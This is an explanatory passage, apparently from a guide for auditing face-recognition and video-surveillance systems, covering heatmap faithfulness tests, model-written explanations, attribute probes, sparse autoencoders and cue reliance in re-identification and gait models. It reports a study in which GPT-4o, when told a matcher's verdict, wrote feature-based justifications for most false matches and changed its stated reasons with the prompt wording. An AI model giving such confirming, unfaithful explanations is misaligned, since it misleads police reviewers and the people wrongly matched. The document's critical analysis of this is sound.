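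The black and white values were more extreme than anything in the scans, so black patches on a photograph may do less damage. The network was also right only 57% of the time, on a task with three possible answers. But the results show how much the choice of covering can change the assessment of a heatmap. Removing patches from the computation avoids the problem only for transformers, networks that process a picture patch by patch, and requires white-box access.

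Tests of face heatmaps can also contradict each other. Ozturk and colleagues compared heatmaps for an ArcFace network on pairs of photographs of the same person. On LFW, a random map scored 0.658 on both the Deletion test, where lower is better, and the Insertion test, which uncovers the marked pixels first and where higher is better. Maps from xSSAB, a gradient-based method, scored 0.481 on Deletion, much better than random, but 0.660 on Insertion, about the same as random.

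An auditor can reduce the risk of being misled by covering the pixels a heatmap marks in several ways, comparing the heatmap with a random one each time, and trusting only conclusions that hold for every way of covering them. Some researchers instead retrain the network on pictures with the marked pixels removed, so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. But retraining creates a new network, which may use different cues from the one the police have.

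### Explanations in words

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and produces text. An officer could read that two noses differ, which is easier to understand than a coloured patch on a heatmap, but a written explanation needs the same tests of faithfulness as a heatmap.

*VerLM*, by Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues (January 2026), presents a model that compares two faces and explains its answer. To produce the training texts, the researchers had the language model Llama write a caption for each photograph. They then told it whether the two photographs in each pair showed the same person and had it combine the captions into a paragraph of similarities and differences. They did this for 79,771 pairs and report that human annotators verified the texts.

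Some of these texts describe the captions more than the faces. The text comparing two photographs of one woman reports a minor difference in "the level of detail regarding facial hair", presumably because only one caption mentioned facial hair.

VerLM's output depends on templates from a face recognition network, but VerLM is trained to reproduce text that Llama wrote. If the face network separated people entirely by their hair, the training texts would still describe eyes, noses and jawlines, and VerLM would learn to do the same. Hannan and colleagues scored the explanations by their similarity to Llama's texts and left tests of faithfulness to future work.

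In *Found in Translation*, Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) base written explanations more closely on the matcher's behavior. They remove the same region, such as the nose, from both photographs and measure how much the similarity score changes. A language model then describes these measured changes. The text can still be wrong if covering the nose affects the network for reasons other than the loss of the nose, but an auditor can check each sentence against the measured change in score.

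### A second model's account of a match

Police could also ask a general-purpose model to explain the verdict of a separate face matcher. Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and AdaFace, a matcher similar to ArcFace. They gave GPT-4o 200 pairs of photographs, half of which AdaFace had judged wrongly, with three different prompts for each pair. The first prompt stated AdaFace's score and verdict and asked for an explanation. The second gave the score without naming AdaFace or stating the verdict. The third only asked whether the photographs showed the same person, and why. The table shows how often GPT-4o reached the right conclusion.

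| AdaFace's verdict | Told score and verdict | Told score only | Told neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| False non-match | 10 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Correct match | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Correct non-match | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

When GPT-4o was given AdaFace's verdict, its explanations supported 44 of the 50 false matches. One explanation was that AdaFace had aligned the eye spacing, nose shape and lip proportions and had ignored superficial differences such as hair and a cap. GPT-4o's input included the photographs and a score, but not AdaFace's templates or weights. That input would have been the same if AdaFace had matched the pair because of the lighting, so the explanation is not evidence of what AdaFace used.

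The experiment also measures how faithfully GPT-4o explained its conclusions. The photographs were the same with every prompt, so any change in the answer came from the wording. Between the first prompt and the third, the conclusion changed for 84 of the 100 pairs that AdaFace had judged wrongly. Yet GPT-4o gave facial features as its reasons. In the example above, it cited eye spacing as evidence for a match with the first prompt and against a match with the third.

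Sony and colleagues conclude that models such as GPT-4o can make face recognition easier to explain. Their results better support asking such a model for a second opinion without telling it the matcher's verdict. GPT-4o was right about all 200 pairs from LFW when it judged them independently, but it may have recognised some of the faces because LFW consists of photographs of public figures. On 4,000 harder pairs from another collection, it was right 74% of the time. Newer models may be less influenced by a stated verdict, but they would have no more information about the matcher's internal values.

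A model that makes the match itself can also give reasons that leave out important cues. In *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026) asked four vision-language models to score pairs of faces and justify the scores. The researchers used uncropped photographs because earlier work suggested that such models benefit from the surroundings. But they also told the models to consider features such as the eyes, nose and jawline, and to ignore the background and clothing. A justification that mentions only facial features may therefore be a result of this instruction.

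The area around a face may affect whether a model matches it. Sony and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, a related kind of model that compares images without writing explanations. At a false match rate of 0.01%, it recognised 65% of same-person pairs from tight crops and 82% from wider ones that showed more of the hair, ears and shoulders. An auditor could check a written justification by replacing the background and leaving the face alone. If the score changes, the justification has left out a cue.

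### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Adebayo and colleagues also tested explanations on 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how strongly they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some classifiers were sound and others relied on a planted false cue. The researchers warned one group about possible false cues but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

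| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tests of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

People who saw heatmaps trusted the faulty classifiers less than people who saw no explanation, giving them a median rating of 3 compared with 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so most of these people still didn't reject a classifier that relied on the wrong cue. The only group that mostly rejected the faulty classifiers was the warned group with concept tests. These tests measure how strongly a named concept, such as the tag, affects the output, so they too depend on somebody suspecting the right cue.

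People's opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for this kind of test. Participants in Doh and colleagues' study preferred explanations based on named parts of the face to ordinary heatmaps, but this doesn't show that they could spot a wrong match. In the breast scan study by Poolpol and colleagues, most of the methods marked the tumour in malignant cases, so their maps would have looked reasonable to a doctor, but the maps differed greatly in how faithful they were.

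Judging whether to deploy a dog classifier is also a different task from checking a face match in the street. A more relevant experiment would give police reviewers a mix of true and false matches, with and without explanations, and count how many of each they accepted. If reviewers accepted more of both when given explanations, the explanations would have raised trust without helping reviewers tell true matches from false ones.

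## Which personal attributes does a face template record, and does matching depend on them?

Most of the methods described so far use pictures and scores. An auditor who also has templates, the lists of numbers that a system compares, can look for an attribute in those numbers. Getting templates usually requires the vendor's help or a legal power to demand access.

### Training an attribute classifier

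The auditor needs photographs with known attributes and the template of each one. The simplest attribute classifier is a weighted sum of a template's numbers:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅₁₂a₅₁₂ + c

Training sets the weights w and the constant c so that the score is positive for people with the attribute, such as glasses, and negative for people without it. Training does not change the face network. If the classifier then predicts the attribute correctly from new templates, the templates record the attribute.

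*Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) tested 113 attributes, 40 from CelebA (a collection of celebrity photographs) and 73 from LFW. It used a small neural network instead of a weighted sum, and applied it to templates from ArcFace and FaceNet, an older network whose templates have 128 numbers.

Two controls make the results easier to trust. Nobody appeared in both the training and the test photographs, so the classifier couldn't succeed by identifying someone who had been labelled as wearing glasses in training. The researchers also reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy for people with the attribute and the accuracy for people without it. If 2% of people are bald, a classifier that always predicts "not bald" is right 98% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%.

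The classifier exceeded 90% balanced accuracy for 39 attributes. For another 35, it did so only on the half of the templates for which it was most confident. It fell short of 90% even there for the remaining 39. These are some of the results for CelebA, over all templates:

| Attribute | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Bald | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| Wearing a hat | 95.4% | 92.8% |
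| Wearing lipstick | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Eyeglasses | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| Young | 85.5% | 83.6% |
| Big nose | 77.4% | 75.8% |
| Pale skin | 76.0% | 71.9% |
| Smiling | 80.1% | 71.7% |
| Narrow eyes | 66.5% | 60.7% |

Hats and glasses were easier to predict than features of the nose or eyes, even though they are removable and a face matcher is supposed to ignore them. This may be partly because people rarely disagree about whether somebody is wearing a hat but often disagree about whether a nose is big, and no classifier can accurately predict inconsistent labels.

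A low figure is therefore weak evidence that the attribute is missing. Terhörst and colleagues note that the pattern may be too complex for the classifier, or there may be too little training data. Using templates from the same network, ArcFace, their classifier predicted sex with 98.4% accuracy on CelebA but only 83.9% on LFW. LFW is much smaller, and the researchers had discarded about half its labels as unreliable. On LFW, the classifier also identified Black people with 95.3% accuracy from FaceNet templates and 63.2% from ArcFace templates. A vendor couldn't reasonably cite the 63.2% figure as proof that ArcFace does not record ethnicity.

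High figures can also mislead, because attributes occur together. Very few men in CelebA wear lipstick. Suppose that half the photographs show women, and that 80% of the women and none of the men wear it. A classifier that recognised only sex, and answered "lipstick" for every woman, would correctly classify all the wearers and 50 of every 60 non-wearers. Its balanced accuracy would be 92%, about the same as the figure for ArcFace, so that figure doesn't show whether the templates record lipstick or only sex. The auditor can find out by training and testing a lipstick classifier on women alone.

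### How far can a recorded attribute move a score?

Most face systems compare whole templates, so anything that a weighted sum can read from a template also enters the similarity score. If w is the classifier's list of weights, rescaled to length 1, the similarity of two templates splits exactly into two parts:

similarity(a, b) = (w · a) × (w · b) + (everything else)

The first part can be very small even when the classifier is very accurate. Suppose w · a averages 0.1 for people with glasses and −0.1 for people without, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. The classifier is then right about 98% of the time. But glasses add only about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the score for two people who both wear them, and subtract about 0.01 if only one does.

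Glasses hardly affect whether two photographs of the same person match. If the person takes off their glasses for one of the photographs, a similarity of 0.71 falls to about 0.69, still far above a threshold of 0.40. Glasses matter more when the photographs show two strangers. Strangers who both wear glasses, or both don't, falsely match roughly three times as often as pairs in which only one does, because their similarity is 0.02 higher, as in the beard example.

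So an auditor who finds that templates record an attribute should ask how much it contributes to the score. The split can't isolate that contribution, because the weights may reflect something that accompanies the attribute. The weights for lipstick, for example, may reflect sex. The auditor has to change the attribute itself to separate the two.

### How attributes arrange the templates

Leroy and colleagues tested whether attributes affect the distances between people's templates, which is closer to what a matcher does than training a classifier is. They used photographs of 1,965 celebrities, 40 attributes and five face networks. For each value of an attribute, they kept at most one photograph per person so that pairs of photographs of the same person couldn't distort the result.

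For the attribute "male", for example, the researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the distances between pairs of men with the distances between men and women. For any given distance, a certain share of the pairs in each set are closer than that. The statistic is the largest difference between the two shares across all distances, so it is 0 if the sets have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. The researchers repeated this with pairs of women in place of pairs of men and averaged the two results.

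This test would detect the separate regions for men and women, which the model was not trained to produce. In the earlier example, strangers from the same group had an average similarity of 0.1 and strangers from different groups 0, both with a standard deviation of 0.08. If distance is 1 minus similarity, 73% of same-group pairs are closer than 0.95, but only 27% of different-group pairs are. The test statistic is the difference, about 0.47.

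For most of the 40 attributes, the difference was statistically significant at the 0.001 level. That level is easy to reach here because a sample of 500 people on each side gives about 125,000 same-value distances, and the standard test treats them as independent, although each person appears in hundreds of them. With so many distances, a difference between the shares of less than one percentage point would count as significant. The size of the statistic is more informative than its significance. No attribute split people into clearly separate clusters, and most attributes had a larger effect on FaceNet than on ArcFace.

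But even the size of the statistic can understate the risk of false matches, because it depends on the bulk of the pairs, while false matches come from the few with the highest scores. In the glasses example, the shift of 0.02 gives a statistic of only 0.10 but triples the false match rate.

Leroy and colleagues also measured how much each attribute varies between photographs of the same person. Smiles vary a lot, while baldness varies little. The attributes that varied least tended to affect distances between templates most, with correlations between −0.57 and −0.66 in the five networks. This pattern would be expected if training rewards any cue that stays the same across a person's photographs. It also fits with Terhörst and colleagues' finding that templates record hats and glasses, though a cue can be easy to read from a template without contributing much to the distance between templates.

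These comparisons involve different people, so they have the same weakness as error rates by group. To change one attribute at a time, Leroy and colleagues generated more than 120,000 pictures of 40 artificial people, varying pose, age, hair colour, lighting or expression. They also altered the brightness, hue and quality of pictures directly. They checked that no change moved a template much further than a second photograph of the same person typically would.

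They then compared the directions in which templates moved:

energy = average of (1 − u · u′)

Here u and u′ are unit vectors giving the directions in which two nearby templates of the same person move when the attribute changes slightly. The energy is 0 if they always move in the same direction and 1 if the directions are on average at right angles. The researchers interpret a high energy as a sign that the network has learned to filter the attribute out. To check this, they further trained ArcFace and a similar network, AdaFace, on artificial people who varied in only one attribute, and the energy rose most for that attribute. In the original networks, the energy was highest for low-level properties such as lighting and lowest for head angle and age.

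The energy does not measure how far the templates move. A network might respond to age by moving every template a tiny distance in the same direction, which would give a low energy but hardly change any score. The measure also compares directions only among pictures of the same person, while the important comparison for false matches is between people. If growing a beard moves every man's template in the same direction, the templates of two bearded strangers end up closer together. An auditor could measure this by computing the average movement for each of many men and checking whether the directions agree.

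### Making templates forget

If matching doesn't depend on an attribute, a network trained to remove it from the templates should be just as accurate at matching. *The Good, the Better, and the Best* tested this with gradient reversal. During training, an extra classifier learns to predict the attribute from the template. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the classifier's training signal before it reaches the face network, so updates that would have made the attribute easier to predict make it harder instead.

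The researchers trained several networks on about 252,000 photographs. Every network in the table except the first also learned to predict attributes of the eye area, mouth and nose. Accuracy is the average over five tests of whether two photographs show the same person.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Identity only | 84.13% |
| Identity, eye area, mouth and nose | 84.66% |
| The same, forgetting hats and earrings | 84.74% |
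| The same, forgetting hair | 84.04% |

Removing the network's information about hats and earrings raised accuracy by 0.08 points. Different random starting weights could easily produce a change that small, and accuracy rose in only three of the five tests, so it is safer to conclude that losing this information did no harm than that it helped. Removing information about hair lowered accuracy by 0.62 points, and accuracy fell in four of the five tests.

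The hair result probably reflects the photographs as much as the faces. A classifier given only hair labels, such as "bald" or "black hair", could tell whether two photographs showed the same person 79.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hair would be a less reliable guide in police searches, where years may separate a custody photograph from a CCTV image.

The technique has two drawbacks for an auditor. Like other methods that retrain the network, it tests a new network rather than the one the police use. And the templates may still contain the attribute even if the classifier used in training can no longer detect it, so somebody should train a new attribute classifier on the finished templates. A vendor that advertises templates without ethnicity or sex should be able to show the results of that check.

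### Rewriting a template as a few features

Attribute classifiers can find only what the auditor has labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites each template as a combination of a few features out of thousands, in two steps:

z = TopK(W(x − b))

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

In the first step, it subtracts a constant b from the template x and multiplies the result by a table of weights W, which gives one value for each of M features. It then keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero, an operation called TopK. In the second step, it rebuilds the template by multiplying each feature's direction (d₁ to d_M) by that feature's value and adding the results. Training adjusts W, b and the directions to make the rebuilt template x̂ as close to x as possible.

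In the earlier example with three numbers, the first stranger's template was (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). An autoencoder might rebuild it as 0.77 × (0.78, 0.62, 0) + 0.64 × (0, 0, 1), using one feature for the shape of the face and another for long braids. Researchers hope real features will be as easy to recognise. A collection of photographs contains thousands of traits, but any one face shows only a few, so an autoencoder limited to a few features at a time tends to give each trait its own feature.

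Researchers first used sparse autoencoders widely on language models, and *Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) was an early attempt to use them on faces. Rot, Jutreša and colleagues (2025) then released *FaceMINT*, a free software library with four kinds of sparse autoencoder, and tested it on AdaFace and a second face network, SwinFace. To find out what a feature stands for, a user can search a collection for the photographs that activate it most and look for what they have in common, which requires only the photographs and their templates. The software can also start from noise and adjust an image until it activates the feature as strongly as possible, but this requires the network's weights.

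Looking through thousands of features by hand is slow, and two people may describe the same photographs differently. Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) automated the task of naming the features in *SCOUT*.

### Finding the feature for "bald"

SCOUT starts from a phrase and looks for a feature that matches it. Todorov and colleagues trained autoencoders on roughly 17 million templates from each of four face networks. Each autoencoder had 8,192 features, about 32 of which were active for each template. To find a feature for baldness, the researchers used CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a picture fits a phrase, to compare every photograph with phrases such as "hairless head" and "thick hair". They kept the 1,024 photographs with the highest baldness scores and the 1,024 with the lowest.

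Each feature then gets a selectivity score:

selectivity = (share of bald photographs in which it is active) − (share of the others in which it is active)

If a feature is active in 60% of the bald photographs and 3% of the others, its selectivity is 0.57. To calculate a second score, agreement, the software takes the photographs that activate the feature most, from 10,000 different people, and finds the share that CLIP labels as bald. SCOUT discards features with less than 80% agreement.

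Finally, SCOUT changes the template. It adds the feature's direction d, rescaled to length 1, and then returns the template to length 1:

x′ = (x + αd) / |x + αd|

The number α sets the strength of the change. A separate decoder network turns the new template into a picture of a face, and CLIP scores how bald the face looks, this time using different phrases. The table gives results for the feature SCOUT chose in each network. The last column is the average increase in CLIP's baldness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 100 photographs.

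| Face network | Selectivity | Agreement | Increase at α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 0.719 | 99.9% | 0.527 |
| ArcFace | 0.572 | 99.9% | 0.495 |
| AdaFace, transformer version | 0.794 | 100.0% | 0.487 |
| CosFace, transformer version | 0.593 | 92.3% | 0.283 |

For ArcFace, the researchers tested four other features, including "gray beard" and "sunglasses", with two independent decoders. Both decoders produced faces with more of the named trait, so the effect isn't specific to one decoder. This is good evidence that templates record these traits and that SCOUT can locate directions associated with them.

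SCOUT also found features for traits that an auditor using a standard list, such as CelebA's 40 attributes, would not test. One AdaFace feature responds to a dot on the forehead, with 82.5% agreement. Many Hindu women wear such a mark, so the feature could act as a proxy for religion or ethnicity.

However, a single feature may record only part of a trait. Most of the photographs that strongly activate ArcFace's "smiling" feature show smiles (83.9% agreement), but its activity differs by only 25 percentage points between smiling and unsmiling photographs (a selectivity of 0.249). Other features probably record smiles too, so if an auditor removed this one and the score didn't change, smiles could still affect the score.

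### Adding a feature to one template

Todorov and colleagues tested whether these changes leave identity intact using pairs of photographs of the same person from LFW. They changed the template of one photo in each pair and compared it with the template of the other. They did this for all 8,192 directions in each network at a high strength (α = 1), with the match threshold set beforehand at a false match rate of 1%.

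Before the changes, the false non-match rate was between 0.20% and 0.33%, depending on the network. The most disruptive direction in any network raised it from 0.23% to 0.73%, which is 15 more missed matches among the 3,000 mated pairs in LFW's standard test. At this threshold, strengthening any single feature in one photograph almost never stops the system from recognising the person, so these decisions hardly depend on baldness even though the templates record it.

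Most of this result follows from geometry, so it is less informative about particular features than it seems. If a direction is at right angles to a template, adding it with strength α gives a new template whose similarity to the original is 1/√(1 + α²). That is 0.98 for α = 0.2 and 0.93 for α = 0.4, almost exactly the similarities SCOUT reports for baldness. A random direction would usually give about the same numbers.

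By the same calculation, a typical same-person score falls from 0.71 to about 0.50 at α = 1. If strangers' scores follow a bell curve with the mask-removal study's average of 0.04 and standard deviation of 0.08, a false match rate of 1% corresponds to a threshold of about 0.23. Nearly all same-person pairs would still match at that threshold, but police systems use much stricter ones. With a threshold of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for same-person scores, the false non-match rate would rise from about 0.1% to about 7%.

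### Adding it to two strangers

To test whether a feature causes false matches, the auditor has to add it to the templates of two different people and see whether their similarity rises. Mated pairs can't show this because both templates come from the same person. If the two people's templates start with a similarity of 0 and the feature's direction is at right angles to both, their new similarity is α²/(1 + α²). The table compares this with the effect of changing one template in a mated pair that starts at 0.71.

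| Strength α | Same person, one template changed | Strangers, both templates changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At α = 0.2, the mated pair's score falls by 0.01, too little to notice. The strangers' score rises by 0.04, which raises the false match rate about ninefold at a threshold of 0.40 if strangers' scores follow the same bell curve. At α = 1, the strangers match. The same feature can therefore be harmless in SCOUT's test yet be a serious cause of false matches. Todorov and colleagues designed SCOUT to edit templates without losing the person's identity, and mated pairs are the right check for that purpose.

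These figures again hold for any direction at right angles to the templates, so the auditor needs to know how large α is in real life. The auditor can estimate it by comparing templates of the same men with and without beards, from real or edited photographs, and measuring how far the beard moves them along the feature's direction. The auditor can then add that amount to the templates of many strangers. Templates of 10,000 people give about 50 million pairs with no extra photographs. With that many pairs, the auditor can test much stricter thresholds than 1,000 edited pairs would allow, although pairs that share a person aren't independent.

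For a disputed match, the auditor can instead remove the feature from both templates by subtracting the amount the autoencoder assigned to each. This is like striking out the hairstyle number in the braids example.

A further limitation of changing a template is that the face network never processes the result, so the change shows how the comparison responds to a changed number but not how the network responds to a shaved head. Todorov and colleagues compared SCOUT with StyleCLIP, a program that edits pictures. At each method's strongest average increase in baldness, templates of the edited pictures had a similarity of 0.49 to the originals, while SCOUT's edited templates had a similarity of 0.91. They count the higher similarity in SCOUT's favour because the identity is better preserved. For an auditor, the lower figure may be more informative, since it includes the network's response to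 the new picture. It also includes the effect of anything else that StyleCLIP changed in the face, so the auditor would have to check the pictures.

### What the features leave out

SCOUT's rebuilt templates have an average similarity of 0.77 to 0.83 to the originals, only slightly higher than the similarity between two photographs of the same person. Squaring these figures shows that the features account for about 60% to 70% of a template. A list of features would miss any cue in the remaining 30% to 40%, however carefully the features were named.

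An autoencoder with more features reconstructs face templates more accurately. Rot and colleagues' autoencoder for AdaFace has 65,536 features, 400 of them active at a time, and its reconstructed templates have a similarity of 0.9998 to the originals. But 400 active features are hardly easier to interpret than the template's own 512 numbers.

Retraining the autoencoder can also change its features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points and paired up the most similar features. In a general image network, the overlap between the sets of active features was 0.52, so two autoencoders with 40 active features each would share about 27. In a language model, the overlap was 0.40, or about 23 of 40. Nelson and colleagues also prove that two autoencoders can have the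 same list of features and rebuild the data equally well but differ in which features are active.

Face templates may behave better or worse than this. Until someone measures how they behave, an auditor should train several autoencoders and rely only on features that appear in all of them. Otherwise, a defendant could train another autoencoder in which the suspicious feature has a different name or no name.

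The names are a separate source of error because they come from CLIP, which selects the photographs, measures the agreement and scores the final faces. Using different phrases to score the final faces guards against a badly chosen phrase, but not against a mistake in CLIP. If CLIP rated older men as balder than they are, SCOUT could give the name "bald" to a feature that partly records age, and all of its checks would support that name.

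Some evidence suggests that this kind of naming can fail. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing which sparse features to target when trying to remove gender from CLIP's own representations of pictures. Choosing the features whose activity followed CLIP's scores for "male" and "female" missed the relevant ones. Comparing each feature's activity in labelled photographs of men and women worked much better. SCOUT chooses features differently and applies them to face networks, so it may not have the same problem. But an auditor can avoid the risk by checking each important name against photographs that people have labelled.

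Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Todorov and colleagues ran everything on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Training took about 20 minutes for each autoencoder and a day for each decoder, and testing a new phrase took less than five minutes. But an auditor would also need millions of templates from the vendor's network, which the vendor may not want to provide.

Some researchers have become more sceptical of sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would make research on them a lower priority, as Peng, Movva and colleagues report in *Position* (2026). This followed disappointing results on language models, where simpler methods were better at detecting a concept the researchers had named in advance.

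Sparse autoencoders have been more successful when nobody knew beforehand which concept to look for. Peng and colleagues conclude that the method is best at finding such concepts, and they list auditing among its uses.

For faces, this suggests using ordinary attribute classifiers for sex, age or glasses, and sparse features for cues that nobody has thought of. An auditor could collect the pairs of strangers that a system wrongly matches and list the features that are active in both templates more often than in other pairs of strangers. If a feature for yellow light ranked near the top, the auditor could correct the photographs' colour, rerun the system and count the remaining false matches.

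## Which cues do video models use: clothes, gait, movement or background?

Street cameras often record faces that are too small or blurred to match. Video systems instead use the whole body, and sometimes the whole scene, to follow people across cameras, recognise their walk or flag their behaviour. Their networks can therefore use many cues that an aligned crop of a face leaves out, such as a coat, a limp or the doorway behind the person.

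### The same people in different clothes

Person re-identification turns an image of a body into a template and ranks stored images by their similarity to it. On Market1501, a standard benchmark, the model in *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) ranked an image of the right person first 96.5% of the time (its rank-1 accuracy). Traditional re-identification methods assume that people don't change clothes.

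Other benchmarks show the same people in different outfits. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models on several of them, including PRCC (221 people with two outfits each) and LTCC (152 people with up to 14 each). The table gives rank-1 accuracy in per cent.

| Model | PRCC, same clothes | PRCC, changed | LTCC, same clothes | LTCC, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
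| CLIP-ReID | 100 | 61.5 | 84.7 | 36.2 |
| CAL, trained to ignore clothes | 100 | 54.3 | 81.5 | 39.8 |
| Xiao and colleagues' model | 100 | 68.0 | 89.2 | 53.6 |

*QA-ReID* (2026) reports similar results for another recent model, with 64.1% on PRCC and 42.9% on LTCC after a change of clothes.

Clothing may not account for the full size of these drops. In PRCC, the same-clothes images come from one camera and the changed-clothes images from another, so the viewpoint and lighting change along with the outfit. Auditors could better isolate the effect of clothing by filming volunteers in two outfits on the same spot, or by editing the clothes in a single photograph.

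A benchmark that lets models match people in either the same or different clothes can hide how much worse they do when people change. CLIP-ReID's rank-1 accuracy was 99.5% when the PRCC database held images of each person in both outfits, but only 61.5% when people had changed clothes. Rank-1 accuracy only requires the top image to show the right person, and that image can be one in the same clothes. A vendor could therefore truthfully report 99.5% without disclosing the lower figure.

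For the police, mistaking a stranger in similar clothes for a suspect may be a more serious problem than missing a suspect who has changed coats. Xiao and colleagues show examples in which CLIP-ReID picked the wrong person because the clothes were alike. An auditor could measure this by photographing pairs of strangers in their own clothes and then in matching outfits. Religious dress and work uniforms deserve particular attention because many people in a group wear nearly the same thing. If such clothes raise the match scores between strangers, they act as a proxy, like the braids in the imaginary town.

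### Outlines and stick figures

Gait recognition systems remove the colour and pattern of clothes by simplifying the video first. Some reduce each frame to a silhouette, a white shape on a black background, which still shows the person's build and the outline of a coat or bag. Others use a skeleton, the positions of joints such as the knees and elbows, which a separate network called a pose estimator finds in each frame. The skeleton leaves out the body's outline but keeps the proportions of the limbs.

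Gait recognition models may rely on body shape rather than movement. GaitSet, a well-known silhouette model, treats the frames as an unordered set because, as *Watch Where You Move* (2025) explains, a silhouette's appearance already shows which part of the stride it belongs to. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Gait Recognition* (2022) reports that models that used frame order performed worse on footage from uncontrolled settings, although deeper networks later improved their results. Skeleton models also typically make little explicit use of motion, according to *Explicit Time-Frequency Dynamics for Skeleton-Based Gait Recognition* (2026).

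An auditor can separate shape from movement by shuffling or freezing the frames. Shuffling keeps every pose but destroys the order. Freezing repeats one frame throughout the clip, which leaves the person's shape and a single pose. *ALBAR* (2025) describes a frozen-frame test for models that name actions. If a gait system still recognises people in frozen clips, it doesn't need their movement to identify them.

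### What basketball players give away

*Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared these inputs on 4,583 clips of 120 professional basketball players taking free throws. Every player performs the same action, so the action can't reveal who is playing. The researchers removed the background and trained separate networks on colour video, silhouettes and skeletons. The table shows how often one network design, MViTv2, identified the right player.

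| Input | Same jerseys in training and test | Different jerseys in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Colour video | 98.6% | 5.3% |
| Silhouettes | 98.4% | 89.1% |
| Skeletons | 97.8% | 94.0% |

The colour video showed the players' faces and all the movement visible in the silhouettes. The network could have learned to identify players by either, but it evidently relied on their jerseys. Its accuracy may have fallen so low partly because some players' new jerseys resembled ones their teammates had worn in the training videos, which would lead the network to identify the wrong man.

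Lei and colleagues then trained and tested two other networks on shuffled clips:

| Network | Colour, in order | Colour, shuffled | Silhouettes, in order | Silhouettes, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAEV2 | 98.0% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 43.8% |
| UniFormerV2 | 97.5% | 93.9% | 95.7% | 80.8% |

Shuffling the frames hardly affects the colour networks' accuracy, as one would expect if they identify players by their jerseys. It has a much larger effect on silhouettes, where VideoMAEV2's accuracy falls 52 points to 43.8%, but that drop exaggerates how much information about a player's identity is in the frame order. A still-image network given only the first silhouette of each clip identified the right player 77.2% of the time. The shuffled clips contain far more information than one frame, so VideoMAEV2's lower score must partly reflect how badly it performs on shuffled video. Playing the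 clips backwards would be a useful additional test, because it changes the order but keeps the movement smooth.

The researchers also tried to rule out body shape as a cue. They rescaled the clips to remove differences in height, then blurred the silhouettes' edges, which lowered accuracy by only 0.9 to 3.4 points. They conclude that the networks rely on movement rather than fixed shape. But a blurred outline still shows whether somebody is broad or narrow. A stronger test would use a 3D model to give one player's movements to another player's body and check which player the network names.

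### Naming an action from the room

The place is often a good clue to what people are doing, which is what behaviour detection has to decide. In *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019) fitted a simple classifier to the output of a network trained to recognise places. It named the right action in 59.7% of videos from UCF-101, a collection of 101 kinds of action, where guessing would give about 1%.

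That result shows only that a network could use the scene as a shortcut. To test whether action networks encode information about the scene, Choi and colleagues trained a scene classifier on the internal features of one. Its accuracy was 29.7%, compared with 0.3% for guessing. They then retrained the action network so that its features revealed less about the scene and so that it could not name the action when the person was masked out. The scene classifier's accuracy fell to 2.9%, and the action network's accuracy on three other action datasets rose by 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points.

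Testing whether a decision depends on the scene requires changing the video. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) describes three kinds of altered video. One paints out the person, another replaces the background with a plain colour, and the third puts the person in front of a background from a video of a different action. For the first two, the measure is accuracy on the altered videos divided by accuracy on the originals. A model that classifies 80% of the originals and 40% of the videos without a person correctly would have a background ratio of 0.5.

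*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) tested models on videos with swapped backgrounds, such as a person eating ice cream on a basketball court. The models chose from five answers: the person's action, the action that matched the background and three unrelated actions.

| Model | Named the person's action | Named the background's action |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only, a video classifier | 35.8% | 55.4% |
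| CLIP, which saw one frame | 29.3% | 53.7% |
| InternVL3-78B, a vision-language model | 45.7% | 48.4% |

InternVL3-78B chose one of the three unrelated answers only 5.9% of the time, or about 2% each, so it was about 25 times as likely to choose the action suggested by the background as any particular unrelated one. Larger models in the same family named the person's action more often but made about as many background errors. Showing the model more frames reduced those errors.

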